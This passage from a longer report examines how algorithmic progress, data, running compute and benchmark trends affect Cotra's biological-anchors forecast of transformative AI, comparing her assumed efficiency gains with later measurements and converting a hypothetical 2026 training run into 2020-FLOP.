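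second figure is a very long extrapolation, but it shows how inaccurate a rate measured on 2022 training runs could be at the scale of Cotra's anchors. Researchers with a few years to experiment on a vast computer would probably have noticed the mistake. If so, the 2020 requirement should already include most of the saving, and a forecaster who also counts it as progress since 2020 counts it twice.

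Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of base algorithm also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Moving the base year from 2020 to 2025 changes the figures but not the forecast if a single number converts compute between the two years. If the conversion varies with scale, each amount of compute needs its own.

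Economic models of AI progress usually represent capability as algorithmic quality times compute, as does the 2020-FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this form misspecified, because past algorithmic improvements have helped more at large scales. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* more cautiously treats the pattern as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

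Differences between tasks also make conversion difficult. Researchers measure progress on tasks they can train for directly, such as recognising images. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so any savings in the compute needed for one have to come from techniques developed for other purposes. Cotra pointed out that halving this compute might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. A large efficiency gain on one of them would then reduce the total only a little. This was one of her reasons for assuming slower progress than the benchmarks showed.

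### Data and running compute

Two training runs that use the same algorithm and the same number of FLOP can still produce different models if one has better data. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers of a newer collection reported a tenfold gain. We can count such gains as algorithmic progress, which keeps the arithmetic simple. But data, unlike algorithms, can run out. A run of 10^35 FLOP needs data or training environments on a matching scale, and Cotra's requirement assumes that they exist. Davidson treats a shortage of data as a limit of his framework.

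The compute for running a model raises a different problem, because developers can substitute it for training compute. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which improves the answer but uses more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the benefit is equivalent to ten times more compute in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

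Suppose that a model needs 10^30 FLOP of training if it uses 10^15 FLOP per answer, but only 10^29 if it can use 10^17 FLOP per answer. By training compute alone, the second design is ten times more efficient. It saves 9 × 10^29 FLOP in training but uses about 10^17 FLOP more per answer, so the extra compute cancels the saving after about nine trillion answers. The second design uses far less total compute if the model only has to solve a few difficult research problems, but it may not if the model does much of the world's work. Cotra's transformative model has its effect through many running copies.

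Davidson extends his model to let developers substitute running compute for training compute, within limits. Cotra's model can represent this trade only as a lower training requirement, which leaves out the extra compute needed to run the AI. The omission may not have mattered much so far. Astral Codex Ten says AI abilities began to improve visibly faster in about 2024, when developers started making this trade, but that the change was probably too small to show up in a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude.

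FLOP counts hardly reflect some improvements. Flash Attention, a way of organising the calculations in a Transformer, saves time and energy without changing the number of calculations. Other techniques make large training runs less likely to fail. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long texts. The original Transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it would have needed so much memory that the processors would have been almost idle. Later designs need less memory. A developer in 2020 could have done the same work with the same nominal FLOP only on an imaginary machine with unlimited memory. The thought experiment removes this obstacle because the Compute Fairy also provides enough memory to match the compute.

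### A requirement from benchmarks

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a later forecasting model that still uses effective compute, but not the brain as the basis for estimating how much is enough.

The forecasters estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. They use tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes about half the time. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons on coding tasks, judge what horizon the AI would need, and take the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon as the requirement. The trend can curve, because the model allows for slower growth in compute and labour, AI that speeds up AI research, and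 the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

Measuring time horizons answers Yudkowsky's complaint that the brain's use of computation tells us little about how an AI will use it. It also goes some way towards Kosoy's "real life elo", because time horizons can be used to compare the performance of systems that use different algorithms. The trend comes from existing systems, so no one has to imagine what researchers in 2020 would have done with 10^35 FLOP. The tests measure what a finished system can do, so they capture gains from longer reasoning that a count of training FLOP would miss.

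The new requirement also has weaknesses. The forecasters acknowledge that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability. The horizon for full automation is a judgement, like Cotra's weights. The forecasters also assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and one of them guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little.

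Replacing the brain as the basis for the estimate does not fix the multiplier. The model still treats better software as equivalent to more training compute, and in most of its simulations software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. If the benefit of new algorithms depends on the size of the training run, the model misestimates the largest source of progress in its forecast.

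## How fast algorithms improved compared with the forecast

Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years rest mainly on one paper about image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown took six leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. A trend line fitted to the six results gives a halving time of about 16 months. They also cited a similar trend in commercial optimisation software, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

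Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she says she didn't examine it in detail because it mostly predates the deep learning boom and its results are hard to restate as compute saved on a fixed task. She relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

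She then lengthened these times for TAI, because researchers can't yet train for it directly and it may depend on progress on several separate problems. She saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and expected some readers to adjust the other way. She had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main inputs to her model.

If the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. They become 1.4 times as efficient each year with Cotra's two-year halving time, and 1.2 times with her 3.5-year halving time.

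### Early objections

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for admitting how little time she had spent on that forecast but complained, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs.

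The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. About thirty of them predicted how much more efficient training on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, would become by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* derives a halving time of 1.6 years from their answers. The forecasters were more cautious than Cotra about chip prices and spending, but expected faster algorithmic progress.

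The two forecasts are closer than they look, because the superforecasters were predicting progress on a narrow task, while Cotra had lengthened her figures to allow for a general one. Hadshar guesses that Cotra lengthened them by a factor of about 1.7. Applying that factor to the superforecasters' 1.6 years gives 2.72 years, which is well within Cotra's range and barely changes the model's output. Both forecasts soon looked slow, because in December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed result on ImageNet halved every nine months.

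Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, revised Cotra's model in 2022 with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years. Along with different anchor weights and other changes, this brought his median date for affordable TAI training forward to 2036. He also objected to using a single halving time for each anchor. If the true rate could be twice or half as fast, a model with one fixed rate will give too little probability to very early and very late dates. Astral Codex Ten suggests that putting a distribution on the rate might have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

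In 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. The input changes that Hadshar lists concern chips and spending. Cotra raised her estimate of the computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less for them, and developers used more of their capacity. She also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than she had before. Hadshar's comparison still lists her halving times for algorithmic progress as 2 to 3.5 years.

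### Measurements for language models

Ho and colleagues published the best-known measurement for language models in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text in two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improved about 2.7-fold a year, which most later writers round to three. Even a halving time of 14.3 months is much shorter than the two years Cotra forecast.

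Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects this and later estimates:

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Trend lines at fixed capability | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

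The 2024 study's range is wider here because it reflects updated data. Scher's range is an 80% interval, while the others are 95% intervals. The writer's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This estimate includes the later stages of training, which most of the studies hardly cover.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher picks a capability level on an index of benchmark scores, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. Each level gives its own slope. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gives 60-fold a year, while their median gives 16-fold, so the choice of average changes the estimate almost fourfold. A reader of the paper objected that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks and that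 test questions increasingly leak into training data, both of which would make progress look faster than it was.

The statistical models have weaknesses too. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so there are few AI models to fit them to. One of the studies assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any time, and Whitfill argued that this might have inflated its estimated growth rate by up to nine times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main method that new algorithms help equally at every scale, and leaves the alternative for future work.

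Better data probably explains much of the measured gain. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, but could only be made because BERT already existed. Reductions of this kind help developers catch up to a level that others have reached, but can't help whoever trains TAI first. A rate based on catching up is therefore likely to overstate the conversion rate required for Cotra's model.

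*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Methods particular to one developer made a larger difference, with gaps of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. An industry-wide average may therefore be a poor guide to the laboratory with the best methods, which is the one that matters for the date of TAI.

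The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year has less independent support than its frequent use suggests. The range of 2- to 6-fold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a single 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a conservative figure in estimating that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. Threefold is a reasonable low estimate for the calculations below, and nearly all the evidence indicates that progress was faster than Cotra assumed.

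### Falling prices

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, though this is a different quantity from training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, comparing only openly available models to limit the effect of competition on prices. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates this gain at 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and the contribution of hardware at about 1.3-fold.

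These figures measure savings from running a model, not from training it. If a developer trains a small model for longer until it matches a large one, the small model will be cheaper to run but may have taken as much compute to train. The price studies therefore don't confirm the 3-fold rate for training, even though the numbers match.

### How much of the error comes from algorithms

John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. By his figures, Davidson and Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but they improved 3.0-fold. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 implies that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold.

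Alexander concludes that algorithmic progress was the main error and that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close. The growth rates support the first claim. Effective compute grew three times as fast per year as expected, with a factor of 2.3 from algorithms and 1.3 from physical compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error.

The effect on the forecast date is less clear. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers move Davidson's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Crox started from about 2040 and needed two changes to reach 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved full automation of the economy only to late 2034. He also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. By his account, faster growth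 explains about half of the total shift, and the lower training requirement explains the rest.

Cotra's model also sets ceilings on how much algorithms can improve. At 3-fold a year, they would reach a ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude in about 4.2 years and one of 3 orders of magnitude in about 6.3. Counting from 2020, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would reach their ceilings in 2024 and the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 2026, after which the model includes no further progress.

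To see the consequence, we can calculate when a project could afford the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor. We use the same simplified rule as before and start from Cotra's forecast of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run in 2025. Under her price and spending trends, physical compute then grows about 1.9-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Ceiling | Growth in physical compute after 2025 | Median affordable in |
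|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3 OOM | As forecast | 2043 |
| 3-fold a year | 3 OOM | As forecast | 2043 |
| 3-fold a year | None | As forecast | 2032 |
| As forecast | 3 OOM | 3.6-fold a year | 2035 |
| 3-fold a year | 3 OOM | 3.6-fold a year | 2034 |
| 3-fold a year | None | 3.6-fold a year | 2030 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change this date. Cotra already expected algorithms to reach the ceiling by 2040, so faster progress only gets them there sooner. The correction does raise the chance of TAI in the 2020s and early 2030s, and it brings the short-horizon date forward by a year or two. But Alexander's claim also requires removing the ceiling. To make the medium-horizon median affordable in 2032, algorithms would have to improve by almost 6 OOM over those of 2020, twice as many as Cotra allowed. Nobody has measured how much further algorithms can improve,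 so this part of the correction is a guess.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different objection, which Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient an artificial network would be than the brain from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, the compute requirement has little to do with 2020 algorithms specifically, and it is hard to say from which year a forecaster should start counting progress.

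### Easy and hard tasks

Alexander thinks the forecast was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and most of the simple improvements had already been made. Work at the frontier is harder and leaves more to improve. Cotra reasoned similarly when she gave shorter halving times to the anchors that require more compute, but she also assumed that progress would be slower on TAI than on benchmarks.

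Her adjustment for TAI explains only about a quarter of the error, measured logarithmically. Without it, Hernandez and Brown's result would have given her 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. The rest of the error is the difference between their 2020 measurement and the later ones, which found 3-fold.

The evidence that difficulty explains this gap is mixed. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress for some language models and game-playing systems, which fits Alexander's account. But Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, is also for image recognition, yet it is close to the rate for language. Its 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the original 16 months, so the two estimates may be consistent.

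Scale is another possible explanation. Difficult results usually take large training runs, and some new algorithms save more compute in larger runs. If difficulty is the cause, progress could stay fast after training runs stop growing. But if scale is the cause, Gundlach and colleagues warn that regulation or limits on energy or chips could slow algorithmic progress along with compute.

### A 2026 training run in 2020-FLOP

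Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Developers rarely disclose the compute of their largest runs, so this example assumes that the largest run of 2026 used 10^27 physical FLOP. At the forecast rate of 1.3-fold a year, each physical FLOP would be worth about five 2020-FLOP after six years, and the run would be worth 4.8 × 10^27 2020-FLOP. At the measured rate of 3-fold a year, each would be worth 729, and the run would be worth 7.3 × 10^29.

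| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement | Shortfall at 1.3-fold a year | Shortfall at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2 times | None (73 times the requirement) |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2,100 times | 14 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 620,000 times | 4,100 times |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 6.2 million times | 41,000 times |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^10 times | 1.4 × 10^8 times |
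| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 × 10^13 times | 1.4 × 10^11 times |

At the faster rate, the run exceeds the lifetime anchor's median requirement and comes close to the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra's ceiling would limit the conversion rate for these two anchors to 100, and the run would then be ten times the lifetime requirement and a hundredth of the short-horizon requirement. If no 2026 model is transformative, that is evidence against the lifetime anchor or the conversion rate.

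The medium-horizon median is still a factor of 41,000 away, but on current trends effective compute would reach it in about four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The training run that reached the median would need about 5 × 10^29 physical FLOP, some 500 times as much as the run assumed for 2026.

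Differences in the annual rate compound over six years. If algorithms improve 2-fold a year, one FLOP in 2026 equals 64 2020-FLOP. If they improve 10-fold a year, it equals a million. At the higher rate, the 2026 training run would be 10^33 2020-FLOP, which is 100 times the short-horizon median and one-thirtieth of the medium-horizon median. Both rates lie within the 80% interval in Epoch AI's newsletter.

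These conversions assume that the rate measured on existing models also applies to TAI. If TAI benefits less from new algorithms than benchmarks do, as Cotra expected, the 2026 run is worth fewer 2020-FLOP than the table shows. If the savings are greatest in the largest training runs, the run is worth more.
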